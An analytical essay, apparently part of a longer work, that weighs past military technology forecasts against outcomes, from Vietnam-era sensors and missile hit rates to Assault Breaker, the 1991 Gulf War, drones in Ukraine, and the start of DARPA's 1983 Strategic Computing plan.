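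But only the half in Laos went into operation. The Marines, who disliked the idea, began building the ground barrier in Vietnam in the summer of 1967. The following January commanders sent its sensors to the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh, and work on the barrier never resumed. Melvin Laird, the second defense secretary after McNamara, cancelled it in March 1969. Nobody tested the Joint Chiefs' estimate for the ground barrier, because the divisions were never sent. Nalty puts the cost of the Laos half at $1.68 billion for surveillance equipment, $450 million for laser-guided bombs and modified aircraft, and about $200 million a year to run. McNamara's $1 billion was meant to cover both halves.

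### From a sensor to a bomb

The half of the system in Laos was code-named Igloo White. By late 1969, it could handle an attack on a convoy, from detecting the first vibration to dropping the bombs.

An F-4 jet flew straight and level over a known road at 550 knots and released a string of sensors. Technicians could use photographs taken at each release to locate a sensor to within about 40 to 60 metres. Acoustic sensors, adapted from the Navy's submarine-hunting buoys, hung in the trees or stuck in the ground and picked up engines and voices. Seismic sensors stuck nose-first in the soil and detected vibration. The standard seismic model cost $619 in 1972, and its batteries ran down after some weeks.

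When trucks went by, the sensors transmitted identifying codes. The signals were too weak to reach the control centre at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand, so a propeller aircraft with a crew of 15 or more circled within range and relayed them. About 400 Air Force people worked at the centre with two of IBM's most powerful computers. Every five minutes the computers printed a chart showing how often each sensor had gone off in each of the previous 40 minutes, and an analyst looked for activity that moved along a string. If the sensors were 500 metres apart and each became active two minutes after its neighbour, the trucks were doing 15 kilometres an hour. The analyst could also estimate the length of the convoy from how long each sensor stayed active.

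The last step was new in November 1969. The computer displayed the road on a screen, with a "worm" moving along it at the convoy's estimated speed, and showed when the convoy would reach each of several points that planners had chosen in advance. A controller told jets to hit one of those points when the convoy was due there. The crews found the point by radio navigation, so nobody had to see a truck, and they usually dropped cluster bombs, which covered a stretch about 900 metres long and 330 metres to either side. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that the Air Force was not "bombing a precise point on the ground", since its sensors could not locate a truck that accurately.

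Wind, thunder and animals, especially frogs, set off the seismic sensors. In the early months 40 to 60 percent of the data was lost before it reached the computer, though technicians cut this to about 17 percent by early 1969. American jamming aircraft caused several quiet spells in 1968 that were at first unexplained. Still, the system seems to have measured traffic fairly well on the roads it covered. An Air Force check in 1969 found that the analysts' truck counts were close to those of pilots who could see the road.

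The attacks were harder to judge. Up to mid-January 1970, crews had observed no result, good or bad, for 64 percent of the jet strikes that controllers directed this way. The Air Force called the operation Commando Bolt. Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the Seventh Air Force, doubted that anyone could prove "we killed a single truck with the Commando Bolt operation". The best weapon against trucks was the AC-130 gunship, which carried its own night sensors and mostly found its own targets. Caine estimated that Igloo White had contributed to about 25 percent of the trucks destroyed or damaged in the first campaign.

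### How many trucks?

The Seventh Air Force reported that its aircraft had destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks on the trail in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after that. In April 1971, Senate subcommittee staff wrote that the latest figure was much higher than the embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. They added that even Air Force officers generally discounted the claims by about 30 percent. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted them by 75 percent, which would cut the total for the three seasons from 36,000 to 9,000.

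That discount was a rule of thumb, and Air & Space Forces Magazine fairly calls it arbitrary. The magazine also cites Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, who found that the number of trucks claimed roughly matched the number North Vietnam imported. Mark thought this showed only that the claims were not absurd on their face.

Other Air Force figures make the match look poor. Nalty reports that North Vietnam imported fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970, or fewer than 18,000 in total, compared with claims of 36,000. It still had enough vehicles for a motorised invasion in 1972, so it cannot have lost many more trucks than it imported. Caine put the whole truck inventory in Laos during the first campaign at about 1,300, which would have been gone in a month at the 44 a day that crews were reporting by April 1969. Presumably many of the claimed trucks were damaged and then repaired,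 and some were never hit. Real losses were probably between a quarter of the claim, which was the intelligence agencies' estimate, and a little over half.

Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon office that analysed the war, estimated that only about one twentieth of North Vietnam's imports started down the trail, and that more than two thirds of those supplies got through. Colonel Herman Gilster, an Air Force analyst, judged the campaign more favourably. He argued that deliveries fell sharply in the later seasons, and that North Vietnam may have invaded when it did because its stocks in the South would soon have been too low to fight with. His explanation of the timing is hard to rule out, but it is also hard to reconcile with how much fuel and ammunition the invasion used.

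North Vietnam's countermeasures were mostly cheap. Its soldiers destroyed sensors, drove animals up the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the chemical "people sniffers". One microphone picked up a sergeant ordering a man up a tree to fetch the sensor's parachute, because he wanted its cloth for his girlfriend's dress. Drivers learned to move in the late afternoon, between the day and night shifts of American aircraft. Engineers built a mile or two of new road a day and trained vines over it.

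On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, heavy artillery and several divisions. Some of the tanks had come all the way down the trail undetected. C. V. Sturdevant, an analyst at Pacific Air Forces headquarters, told his commander that the sensors had covered only the roads the Americans knew about. Someone had to find a road before an aircraft could seed it with sensors, and the trail may have had as many as 12,000 miles of road and path. Colonel Sheridan Moran of Air Force intelligence told a House committee that sensors had detected unusual traffic in Laos and just north of the border, but had given no warning that North Vietnam was about to switch from infiltration to open invasion. The two accounts can both be right. The committee was not impressed, and the computers at Nakhon Phanom shut down at the end of the year.

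### Westmoreland's speech

Westmoreland had not liked the barrier either. In 1967 he called it "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical", and he later wrote that no fence, electronic or otherwise, was foolproof without men to cover it by fire. By 1969 he was an enthusiast for sensors. The siege of Khe Sanh probably did most to change his mind. In early 1968, sensors around the base helped aircraft and artillery find the besieging troops, and even the Marines said they worked. Conditions there were close to ideal, because the base was a fixed position with many guns and bombers on call.

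In October 1969 Westmoreland made a historical argument that was better than the forecast he hung on it. At Waterloo, he said, more than 140,000 troops crowded into less than three miles of front. Mobility and firepower had been thinning the line ever since, and the missing piece was knowledge of where the enemy was. He compared the sensors of 1969 to the British tanks at Cambrai in 1917, slow and clumsy machines in which only a few people saw the future. The Army already had a manager for the new systems and was setting up a test centre at Fort Hood in Texas. His claims were these:

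- Battlefields would be under "24 hour real or near real time surveillance of all types", and commanders would follow the action down to squad and platoon level.
- Data links, computer-assisted intelligence and automated fire control would locate, track and target the enemy almost instantaneously.
- The probability of killing a target with the first round would approach certainty.
- Large forces would matter less for "fixing" the enemy, the Army's word for pinning an opponent in place so that others can destroy him.
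- Supply would need fewer intermediate depots, and some units would draw supplies by air directly from the United States.
- No more than ten years separated the Army from all this, given "cooperative effort".

But he also expected "a continuing need for highly mobile forces to surround, canalize, block" the enemy and so make him a better target, however automated the battlefield became. He thought skilled individual soldiers would still be needed too. These caveats were not widely reported. The Texas Observer (1969) commented "Isn't that great? Boy!" after repeating the *New York Times* version, in which machines would take over more of the killing and reduce the need for foot soldiers.

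### Senators and satirists

Congress took longer to react. In July 1970 Senator William Proxmire complained that most senators he had talked to did not know the programme existed. He also objected that sensors could not tell soldiers from women and children, so aircraft might wipe out whole villages, and that much of the equipment was too delicate for rough treatment. A three-man subcommittee held three days of closed hearings that November. The Pentagon laid sensors out on a table, where they beeped at every disturbance in the room. Before the first witness spoke, Senator Barry Goldwater said the technology was possibly "one of the greatest steps forward in warfare since gunpowder".

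Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), a student newspaper, reported the testimony with some relish. Major General John Deane agreed that a sensor could not identify an enemy unless it picked up a revealing conversation, and said that commanders who had doubts would not fire. A major told the subcommittee that the term "false alarm" had been replaced by "non targetable activation". Estimates of the cost differed widely. Proxmire said it was more than $2 billion. John Stennis, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said it was no more than $1.685 billion, which is close to the sum that Nalty gives for surveillance equipment. The subcommittee found that Congress had appropriated $3.25 billion, and *Business Week* guessed that the cost would eventually reach $20 billion.

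The newspaper also pointed out that the programme had no budget line of its own, no prime contractor and no published timetable, so nobody could accuse it of running late or over cost. Westmoreland's ten-year forecast is therefore especially useful, because it gave one of the few public dates for the electronic battlefield.

Proxmire was right about discrimination, and the general in charge practically conceded it. He was only partly right about fragility, since data losses fell a great deal. After 1972, Goldwater's verdict no longer held as a judgement of Igloo White. The oddest successful prediction was the student paper's satire, which imagined soldiers and civilians watching a distant man on a screen and then ordering the strike that killed him. Apart from the civilians, this is a fair description of a drone crew.

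### 1991: half of the battlefield

When Westmoreland's deadline passed in 1979, no army had anything like constant surveillance. The first war that came near it was the Gulf War of 1991. The US Air Force sent two development models of JSTARS, an airliner fitted with a radar that could detect moving vehicles across a large part of the front, day or night. JSTARS tracked Iraqi columns during their attack on the Saudi town of Khafji and again when they fled Kuwait. Aircraft with guided weapons did much of the attacking.

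Conditions were much more favourable than in Laos. Iraq's army was in open desert, could not threaten the aircraft watching it, and had nowhere to hide a moving tank column. Even so, surveillance failed against an enemy that took trouble to hide. Radar that detects movement is of little use against a truck parked under a bridge. American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, but analysts could not afterwards confirm that the aircraft had destroyed any.

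Over the next two decades American drones could watch one house or road in Iraq or Afghanistan for days, but their opponents there had almost no air defences. The drones covered only small areas and did not show a commander the whole battlefield.

### Drones over Ukraine

The war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 came much closer to what the speech described. Both armies flew cheap camera drones, many of them hobby models, over enemy trenches and used the pictures to correct artillery fire. By 2023 they were also flying small explosive drones, which operators steered by video, into vehicles and individual soldiers. General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, wrote that November that each side could see everything the other was doing, and he gave this as one reason for the stalemate.

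By 2025 anything that moved by road within about 10 to 20 kilometres of the front, on either side, was in serious danger. By most estimates, drones were causing most of the casualties. The time between finding a target and hitting it had often shrunk to minutes, and sometimes to nothing when the same drone did both.

Troops changed how they moved. Large armoured attacks became rare and usually ended badly. Russian assaults increasingly consisted of two or three men on foot, or a few on motorcycles, who tried to slip between Ukrainian positions and gather behind them. Supplies went forward at night, by heavy drone or on small ground robots. Some Ukrainian soldiers stayed in the same dugout for months because walking out was more dangerous than staying.

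Surveillance still had gaps. Fog and rain grounded or blinded drones, and Russian troops used foggy days to enter the city of Pokrovsk in the autumn of 2025. Jamming cut drones' video links until drones trailing fibre-optic cable got round it. In August 2024 Ukraine assembled several thousand troops near the border and surprised the defenders of Russia's Kursk region, though Russian officers had reportedly seen signs of a build-up. Colonel Moran had described much the same problem to Congress in 1972. A general with more sensors will see more vehicles but can still misjudge their purpose.

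### Whether surveillance reduced the need for infantry

Westmoreland made a narrower claim than his critics suggested. He thought large forces would matter less for pinning the enemy in place. In Ukraine, drones pinned troops in place with far fewer soldiers than an older army would have used. Front lines also kept thinning, as he predicted. His figures for Waterloo work out at nearly 30,000 troops per kilometre. In 2025 Russia and Ukraine together had over a million troops on a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres, or about 1,000 per kilometre, and most were some way behind the line. A few men might hold several hundred metres of the front.

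Ukraine's shortage of infantry was among its worst problems in 2024 and 2025. Drones could stop most of the soldiers who crossed a field, but infantry still had to keep the few who got through from taking the position. Where Ukrainian positions were far apart, Russian groups walked between them. Ukraine thinned its lines partly to offer drones fewer targets and partly because it lacked men, and it is hard to say how much an army with plenty of drones and men would have thinned its own. Neither army got smaller, but drones clearly shifted soldiers into other jobs. Every drone in the air needed a pilot, and usually several people to prepare, repair and supply it.

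Westmoreland's caveat that an army would still need mobile forces held up less well than the claim it qualified. He was right that it would need troops to corner the enemy, but constant surveillance made mobility the hardest thing to keep. He assumed that only the American army would have sensors, which was reasonable with Vietnam in mind, and did not consider in the speech a war in which both sides had them. When both armies can see each other, whatever moves becomes a target, so columns of vehicles can no longer surround or block an enemy without enormous losses.

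His forecast for supply ran into the same difficulty. The American military did learn to fly materiel across the world quickly, and it closed many intermediate depots. He had also expected forward supply to keep pace with the troops, but in Ukraine it did not. The last 15 kilometres became the hardest part of the journey, and troops often carried the supplies themselves.

### Scores

Sensors had already passed a test at Khe Sanh before Westmoreland spoke, so his ratios below are based on the wait until whole armies fought the way he described. As before, waits for events that have not happened are counted to 2026.

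| Forecast | Date given | Timing | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON barrier (1966) | About a year after go-ahead | Laos half: ratio 1.2 to first operations, 2.2 to a full campaign; ground half never finished | Helped people who kept the job |
| JASON's list of countermeasures (1966) | None | No ratio; all five appeared | Correct |
| Westmoreland: constant surveillance (1969) | 1979 | 2.2 in part (1991); 5.3 more fully (2022) | Replaced many patrols, with drone crews in their place |
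| Westmoreland: almost instant targeting | 1979 | About 5.4 (2023) | Helped people who kept the job |
| Westmoreland: near-certain first-round kills | 1979 | At least 5.7, rising | Guided weapons came close in good conditions; most small drones in Ukraine missed or never arrived |
| Westmoreland: smaller forces to pin the enemy | 1979 | About 5.4 (2023) | Fewer men per kilometre, but no smaller armies |
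| Westmoreland: simpler, more mobile supply | 1979 | At least 5.7 for forward supply, rising | Changed little near the front |
| Westmoreland: mobile troops still needed | None | No ratio | Right about troops, wrong about mobility |
| Proxmire: sensors cannot tell soldiers from civilians (1970) | None | No ratio | Right about those sensors; video has reduced the problem without ending it |

If the "cooperative effort" Westmoreland asked for meant money, the Army mostly did not get it, because Congress lost interest in sensors after 1972. More money would have bought better sensors, but probably not the small drones that eventually worked, because their cheap digital cameras and light lithium batteries came largely from consumer electronics, well after 1979.

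## Weapons that would hit whatever was found

In 1969, Westmoreland promised near-certain first-round kills. American fighter crews had recently finished a three-year bombing campaign in which most of their guided air-to-air missiles missed. These missiles are a good first test of predictions about accuracy because their expected and actual hit rates can be compared numerically.

### Missiles over North Vietnam

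American fighters carried two main types of air-to-air missile. The Sidewinder steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine. The Sparrow steers towards radar energy reflected from the target, so the crew had to keep their radar pointed at the target until the missile reached it. The F-4 Phantom, the main American fighter of the war, could carry four of each but had no gun, so a crew that had used up its missiles was almost defenceless. *Why America's Air-to-Air Kill Ratio Dropped So Much During the Vietnam War* (2025) explains that the Phantom's designers had meant it to shoot down Soviet bombers at long range.

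Pre-war expectations are poorly documented. A contributor to *AIM-7 Sparrow*, a thread on an aviation-history forum, recalls articles that gave the early Sidewinder a 70 percent kill rate in trials. That is second-hand and may be off by a fair amount, but nobody buys a fighter without a gun unless they expect its missiles to work. The results come from CSBA's *Why America’s Mighty Military Doesn’t Always Dominate the Battlefield*, by a Washington defence think tank:

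| Missile | Vietnam, 1965–68 | Vietnam, 1972–73 | Gulf War, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewinder | 16% (29 of 187) | 19% | 67% |
| Sparrow | 8% (27 of 340) | 11% | 51% |

If each shot was independent, a crew that fired all four Sparrows had about a 28 percent chance of at least one hit at the 1965–68 hit rate. At a 70 percent hit rate, the chance would have been above 99 percent.

The gap arose partly because engineers had built the missiles for a different fight. *Freedoms Flying Snake*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, traces the Sparrow to a Navy requirement to hit a large bomber in straight flight from as far away as possible. North Vietnam sent up small fighters that turned hard at low altitude. A forum post gives the Sparrow's minimum range as a mile, and many of these fights took place at closer range. American crews also usually had to identify a target by eye before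 firing, so they could not use the Sparrow's main advantage, its long range.

The trials also made the missiles look more reliable than they were. Test crews fired only when conditions suited the weapon, and officials could class a failure as a "no-test" instead of a miss. In Vietnam the missiles were exposed to rough transport, heat and mould, and pilots often did not know the narrow limits within which a shot could succeed. Hankins (2013) adds in *The Phantom Menace* that early Cold War American doctrine had played down air combat altogether.

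*All the Missiles Work* (Fino 2015) examines why senior Air Force officers, some of them famous fighter pilots, kept trusting the missiles after they had performed poorly in combat. A few lower-ranking officers pushed through the addition of a gun pod under the F-4. On 14 May 1967, F-4 crews from Da Nang carrying the pod fought MiG-17s near Hanoi and shot down two with the gun and a third with a Sparrow missile. Later F-4s had a built-in gun.

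By 1991 the Sidewinder's success rate in war was close to the trial figure from the 1950s. Better missiles explain much of the improvement, but Iraqi pilots were also easier opponents, and many were trying to get away. The forecast was right about what the Sidewinder could become but about 35 years too early, and the Sparrow never quite met its forecast.

### How Assault Breaker was to work

NATO could reach the rear layers of Soviet armour only by sending crewed aircraft through heavy air defences. In 1975 Leland Strom, a radar specialist at DARPA, proposed treating tanks like aircraft, with a radar that would track both the tanks and the missile flying towards them and guide the missile to the tanks. Lincoln Laboratory, where the SAGE air-defence system had been developed, worked out the design. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a history that DARPA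 commissioned, follows the idea from there. Perry told Congress in 1978 that he wanted American forces to see every important target, "make a direct hit on any target we can see" and destroy whatever they hit. That May DARPA began the programme, called Assault Breaker.

A radar aircraft would fly behind NATO's lines and detect vehicles moving far beyond them. A ground station would analyse the data, and a commander would decide whether to attack. A missile would then fly most of the way by inertial guidance, which calculates the missile's position from its movements, while the radar tracked both the missile and the tanks and sent corrections. The missile would release submunitions above the column. These small weapons would each look for a tank without human help.

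DARPA tried two kinds of submunition. General Dynamics made one that glided along a strip 500 to 1,000 metres wide and perhaps several kilometres long, scanned for something that looked like a tank, and dived into it. The other, called Skeet, scanned a much smaller patch as it fell and fired a metal slug into a tank's thin roof from about 100 metres up. The glider covered about 50 times as much ground as Skeet and cost five to ten times as much.

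The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, counted 11 steps between Assault Breaker's first radar sweep and the explosion. Its 1981 report, *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker*, gives no odds for them, but if each step worked 95 percent of the time, the whole chain would work about 57 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it would work about 31 percent of the time. Robert Fossum, the DARPA director who approved the programme, was worried about this and thought the system was "fragile".

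Pentagon officials told the auditors that Assault Breaker could destroy enough vehicles in a few hours to keep Soviet reinforcements from exploiting a breakthrough. The services estimated that a minimum version, covering the two American corps in Germany, would cost $5.3 billion. By then its fielding date had slipped five years.

### What the tests showed

Fossum expected the demonstration to finish in 1981, but it finished in late 1982. Its timing ratio of about 1.3 is better than average for a weapons programme.

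In the last test, five of the General Dynamics submunitions hit five tanks, one each. The tanks were parked, and a radar on the ground stood in for the airborne one. Skeet hit nothing in the final tests. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed all 14 missile flights in *Technology Issues*, a chapter of a 1987 report on attacking Soviet reserves. In three flights everything tested worked, but no flight successfully tested the whole chain. No submunition attacked a moving tank in any of the 14 flights, although the programme was meant to attack moving tanks. The successes came in clear weather, against plain backgrounds, and with targets that gave off extra heat. Soviet tanks were harder to detect than American ones, and Germany, where the weapons were meant to be used, has more fog and trees than New Mexico, where they were tested.

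Cost gave Congress another reason to hesitate. According to the chapter, a terminally guided submunition cost about $50,000, and a 1,000-pound load of them cost about $1 million. Unguided cluster bomblets cost about $100 each.

### What became of the parts

Nobody fielded Assault Breaker as a system. Its parts had separate careers:

- **The radar** became JSTARS, the aircraft that tracked Iraqi columns in 1991. It could show commanders where vehicles were but did not steer missiles in flight.
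- **The Army's missile** became ATACMS. Crews fired 32 of them in 1991, at air-defence sites, supply dumps, rocket batteries and bridges, with bomblets that were no use against tanks. The Pentagon cancelled the version with tank-hunting submunitions in 2003.
- **The Air Force's missile** became a stealthy cruise missile, whose price rose from $728,000 in 1986 to about $2.1 million in 1994, when the Pentagon cancelled it.
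- **Skeet**, the submunition that had missed, was the one that reached the front. The Air Force put it in a bomb that entered service in 1997. On 2 April 2003, according to Burnham, in *B-52 crews use 'smart-guided' cluster bomb*, bomber crews dropped six of a newer, wind-corrected version on an Iraqi tank column and destroyed the tanks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon* records only one combat use since.

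Engineering was part of the problem. The Army's research chief told Congress that nobody had yet fitted the sensor and warhead into a package small enough for the missile. But Van Atta and colleagues put much of the blame on the services. The Army would have had to depend on a radar carried by Air Force aircraft, which it feared would be busy elsewhere when needed. The Air Force would have had to support Army missiles instead of bombing the tanks itself. The program also competed for money with the tanks the Army wanted to buy and the fighters the Air Force wanted.

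DARPA's *Assault Breaker* credits the programme with laying the foundation for several weapons "ultimately fielded with high success". That is fair to JSTARS but generous to a programme meant to stop Soviet tanks, since the first tank-killing version arrived six years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### Marshal Ogarkov's forecast

Soviet officers took these projects more seriously than the US Air Force did. In their journals, they treated Assault Breaker as a model of what they called a reconnaissance-strike complex, an automated system that finds a target and attacks it at once. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, made the best-known Soviet forecast in the army newspaper *Red Star* in May 1984, about a year and a half after the last Assault Breaker test. He expected new conventional weapons to raise destructive power "by at least an order of magnitude", as translated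 in *The Fab visualizations*, and to bring it close to that of weapons of mass destruction.

According to FitzGerald's *Marshal Ogarkov on the Modern Theater Operation*, Ogarkov expected longer weapon ranges to draw a whole country into the fighting from the start, and opening operations to matter far more than in earlier wars. His 1985 description of a campaign in Europe left out the strategic nuclear forces that his 1982 version had included. FitzGerald plausibly takes this to mean that Ogarkov thought conventional weapons could now decide such a war. Other Soviet officers more modestly compared these weapons with tactical nuclear weapons.

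Ogarkov gave no date, and he was advocating as well as predicting. For years he had warned his own side against falling behind. He lost his post in September 1984, and many observers thought he lost it because of his impatience over new technology, though FitzGerald found no trace of a quarrel about it in Soviet publications. His main example of the coming weapons was a system that the Americans had tested against parked tanks and were about to break up for parts.

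### The military reformers

A loose group of officers, analysts and legislators in Washington, known as the military reformers, expected nearly the opposite. They included John Boyd, a retired fighter pilot, and Pierre Sprey, an analyst who had helped shape the A-10 attack aircraft. Members of Congress from both parties formed a reform caucus in 1981. The reformers forecast that complex weapons would cost too much to buy in useful numbers, spend too much time under repair, and disappoint in war because their makers had tuned them to test-range conditions. They wanted simpler weapons in larger numbers.

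The reformers' best evidence was the Vietnam figures. The simple, cheap Sidewinder had performed better than the complicated Sparrow in both phases of the war, and trials had been misleading about both missiles. To them, Assault Breaker looked like the same mistake on a larger scale. *Technology Issues* takes its tally of the 14 Assault Breaker flights from a 1985 article on the limits of emerging technology by Steven Canby, a defence analyst who shared many of the reformers' views.

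### The 1991 air campaign

The Gulf War tested both forecasts within a few years. Generals showed television audiences videos of laser-guided bombs flying through doors and down ventilation shafts, but showed few misses. Guided weapons made up only about 8 percent of the tonnage that American aircraft dropped, but about 84 percent of the cost of the munitions.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) checked the claims against the records. The Air Force had said that the F-117, the stealth aircraft that attacked Baghdad, hit with 80 percent of its bombs, but the auditors could support only 41 to 60 percent, according to Aviation Week's *On Second Thought*. They judged many claims for the F-117, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs to be overstated, misleading or impossible to verify. Clouds, smoke, dust and humidity had weakened or blinded sensors that the Pentagon had called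 all-weather.

Destroying a target took an average of about 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones, often on the same target. A large laser-guided bomb weighs about a ton, so the slogan "one target, one bomb" was off by a factor of about ten, even before counting the unguided bombs. Across 12 types of target, the average ranged from 0.8 to 43.9 tons for guided weapons and from 6.7 to 152.6 tons for unguided ones. Comparing the low ends and then the high ends, guided weapons needed roughly an eighth to a third of the weight. That is a big gain but short of Ogarkov's tenfold increase, and the comparison is crude because pilots did not use the two kinds against the same mix of targets.

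GAO also questioned the Pentagon's growing reliance on guided weapons, the Los Angeles Times reported in 1996 when a summary came out. *GAO Launches a Dud*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which supporters of the Air Force publish, replied that it was "difficult to imagine worse military advice". The editorial was right that the advice was bad, but wrong about the audit. Satellite-guided bombs arrived in 1999 and solved most of the trouble with cloud and smoke. The guided share of American bombs and missiles rose to about a third in the Kosovo war that year and about two thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

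The reformers' central forecast, that complex weapons would break down in war, failed in 1991. The F-15 fighter and the M1 tank, two of their standard examples of needless complexity, mostly kept working and beat the Iraqis easily. The reformers could reply that Iraq was a weak opponent in open desert, and the auditors agreed that conditions had been unusual, but they had predicted breakdowns. The reformers were right that official accuracy figures would fall when checked, and about prices, as the Air Force's cruise missile showed.

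Ogarkov's prediction held up better. In the 1991 Gulf War, aircraft wrecked much of Iraq's army, supply system and command network in 38 days, and ground troops finished the fighting in 100 hours. His "initial period" had nearly decided the war without nuclear weapons. Many American and Russian officers saw a revolution in military affairs. *Impact of the RMA on Russian Military Affairs*, a study released by the Pentagon, cites a Russian forecast that precision weapons would displace nuclear ones within eight to ten years. That period ended long ago, and Russia still relies on its nuclear weapons. Russia's own attempt at a decisive opening failed in February 2022. Its missiles struck airfields, air defences and headquarters across Ukraine in the first days, but the two armies were still fighting three years later.

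### Jamming

Any weapon guided by outside signals can lose them. The American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by satellite signals, was about as close to a reliable first-round kill as artillery had come. Early in the war in Ukraine, it hit about 70 percent of the time. Daniel Patt, a former DARPA official, told Congress in 2024 that Russian jamming had cut this to 6 percent within about six weeks.

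The small explosive drones that operators steer by video have the same weakness in their video link, which often fades just before impact. This happens because the drone drops below hills or buildings that block the signal, or comes close to a jammer on the vehicle it is attacking. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's drones of this kind failed to reach their targets. Most of those that reached an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a Ukrainian drone unit, counted hits on 43 percent of his unit's sorties, but put the figure at 20 to 30 percent when he included missions the unit had to call off.

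These rates are not much better than the Sidewinder's over Hanoi, but they were enough to change the war because the drones were so cheap. At $500 each and a 20 percent hit rate, a hit costs $2,500. Destroying a tank that takes five hits costs $12,500, a quarter of the 1987 price of one terminally guided submunition. Armies had spent decades trying to raise each weapon's chance of hitting, but the drones worked because a unit could afford to miss. The reformers were right about this, though the electronics in a $500 drone would have struck them as extremely complex in 1985.

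### Automatic final guidance

Drones can get round jamming by using fibre-optic cable or by finishing the attack by themselves. In the second method, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen when the drone is some hundreds of metres away. Software on the drone then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, so the drone can continue the attack if it loses the radio link. Ukrainian and Russian makers had both fielded versions of this by 2025, some as add-on modules costing perhaps $100.

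Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that automatic final guidance could raise drones' hit rates from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. The gain is probably real, since the guidance removes one of the most common causes of failure. But the figure deserves some of the suspicion that people should have had about the Sidewinder's 70 percent. The software can lose a target in smoke, under trees or in poor light, and it does not help when drones break down on the way or crews cannot find a target. The hit rate also does not measure whether a hit destroys a tank under a welded cage.

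Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, had become more fully automated much earlier. Israel's Harpy, in service since around 1990, finds an air-defence radar by its transmissions and dives on it without operator control. It worked early because a transmitting radar is about the easiest battlefield target for a machine to recognise, while a camouflaged tank is among the hardest. By 2025 makers on both sides of the war in Ukraine were testing drones that could pick out vehicles on their own, but a person still chose the target in most attacks.

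Longer-range one-way attack drones, such as Iran's Shahed, mostly fly to coordinates loaded before launch. By the Emirates' count from the first week of the 2026 war, only about 6 percent of Iran's drones escaped interception. Even if all of those hit their targets, the drones' hit rate was lower than the Sparrow's. But the drones still used up defenders' missiles that cost many times as much.

### Scores

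Most of these forecasts gave no date, so the ratios are few.

| Forecast | Date given | Timing | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewinder: about 70% hits (1950s trials) | On entering service | No ratio; 67% in 1991, about 35 years late | Became a fighter's main weapon, but the gun came back |
| Assault Breaker demonstration (1978) | 1981 | 1.3, against parked tanks | Not applicable to a test |
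| Assault Breaker in service (1978) | Slipped five years by 1981 | Never as a system; one submunition used against tanks in 2003 | Mattered in a different job: surveillance, and strikes on softer targets |
| Ogarkov: conventional weapons close to nuclear in effect (1984) | None | No ratio; nearest in 1991 | Right about a quick campaign against a weak army, wrong about a large war |
| Reformers: complex weapons will fail in war (1980s) | None | No ratio | Wrong in 1991; right about prices and the value of numbers |
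| Russian forecast: precision weapons squeeze out nuclear ones (after 1991) | 8 to 10 years | Overdue | Changed little |
| Automatic final guidance: 70 to 80% hits (2025) | None | Too early | So far helps operators, who still choose the target |

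## Computers that would advise or replace pilots and commanders

Guided weapons still needed people to choose their targets, and by the early 1980s American planners thought those people had too much information and too little time. DARPA proposed a remedy in its *Strategic Computing* plan of 28 October 1983.

DARPA illustrated the problem with a radar from an unnamed recent war. The radar was supposed to track aircraft automatically. Enemy aircraft approached in groups of four and split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The computer kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could change the program, so engineers wrote new software at home and flew it out. This took several days, even as a rush job. DARPA wanted computers that could respond to such a tactic as it happened.

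### Five layers, from chips to applications

DARPA arranged the plan in five layers and meant each one to set requirements for the layer below. From the top:

- Applications: a robotic land vehicle, a Pilot's Associate for combat aircraft and a battle-management system for the Navy's carrier groups.
- Intelligent functions: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems.
- Computers: mainly parallel machines, in which many processors work on a problem at once.
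- Chips: silicon, and gallium arsenide, which withstands more radiation.
- Infrastructure: networks, shared research computers and services that would make chips to order.

A vehicle that had to recognise a road needed a vision program, which needed a faster computer, which needed better chips. DARPA called this "pull" and budgeted about $600 million for the first five years of the work.

DARPA promised some applications that would replace people and others that would help them. It imagined sending "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on long reconnaissance and attack missions. It also imagined that people would have "capable associates" for work that needed special expertise, and that leaders would run large organisations with computers as active assistants.

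Most of this depended on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. A rule in a pilot's aid might be to warn of a leak if fuel pressure is dropping and the valve reads open. The rules are separate from the rest of the program, so DARPA expected that people could change them quickly after a surprise like the four aircraft. It also expected an expert system to show which rules had led to its advice, whereas ordinary programs were "black boxes" to their users. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules applied at 12,000 a second, 15 times as many rules and at least 120 times the speed.

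### Why the plan had dates

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, agreed about the research but not about what to promise. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman (2002) describe the disagreement in a history, also called *Strategic Computing*, which DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding.

Cooper had earlier run a NASA centre, where a new computer he approved within a week was delivered six years later, four years after he had left. When he privately tried out Kahn's idea in Congress, people liked it but told him that $600 or $700 million of new money would need a clear, hard-hitting proposal. "Technology base" meant little to anyone outside computing, but Congress could check whether a named machine was ready by a set date. Japan had also just announced its Fifth Generation computer programme, which Cooper did not think was much of a threat but found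 useful for getting money.

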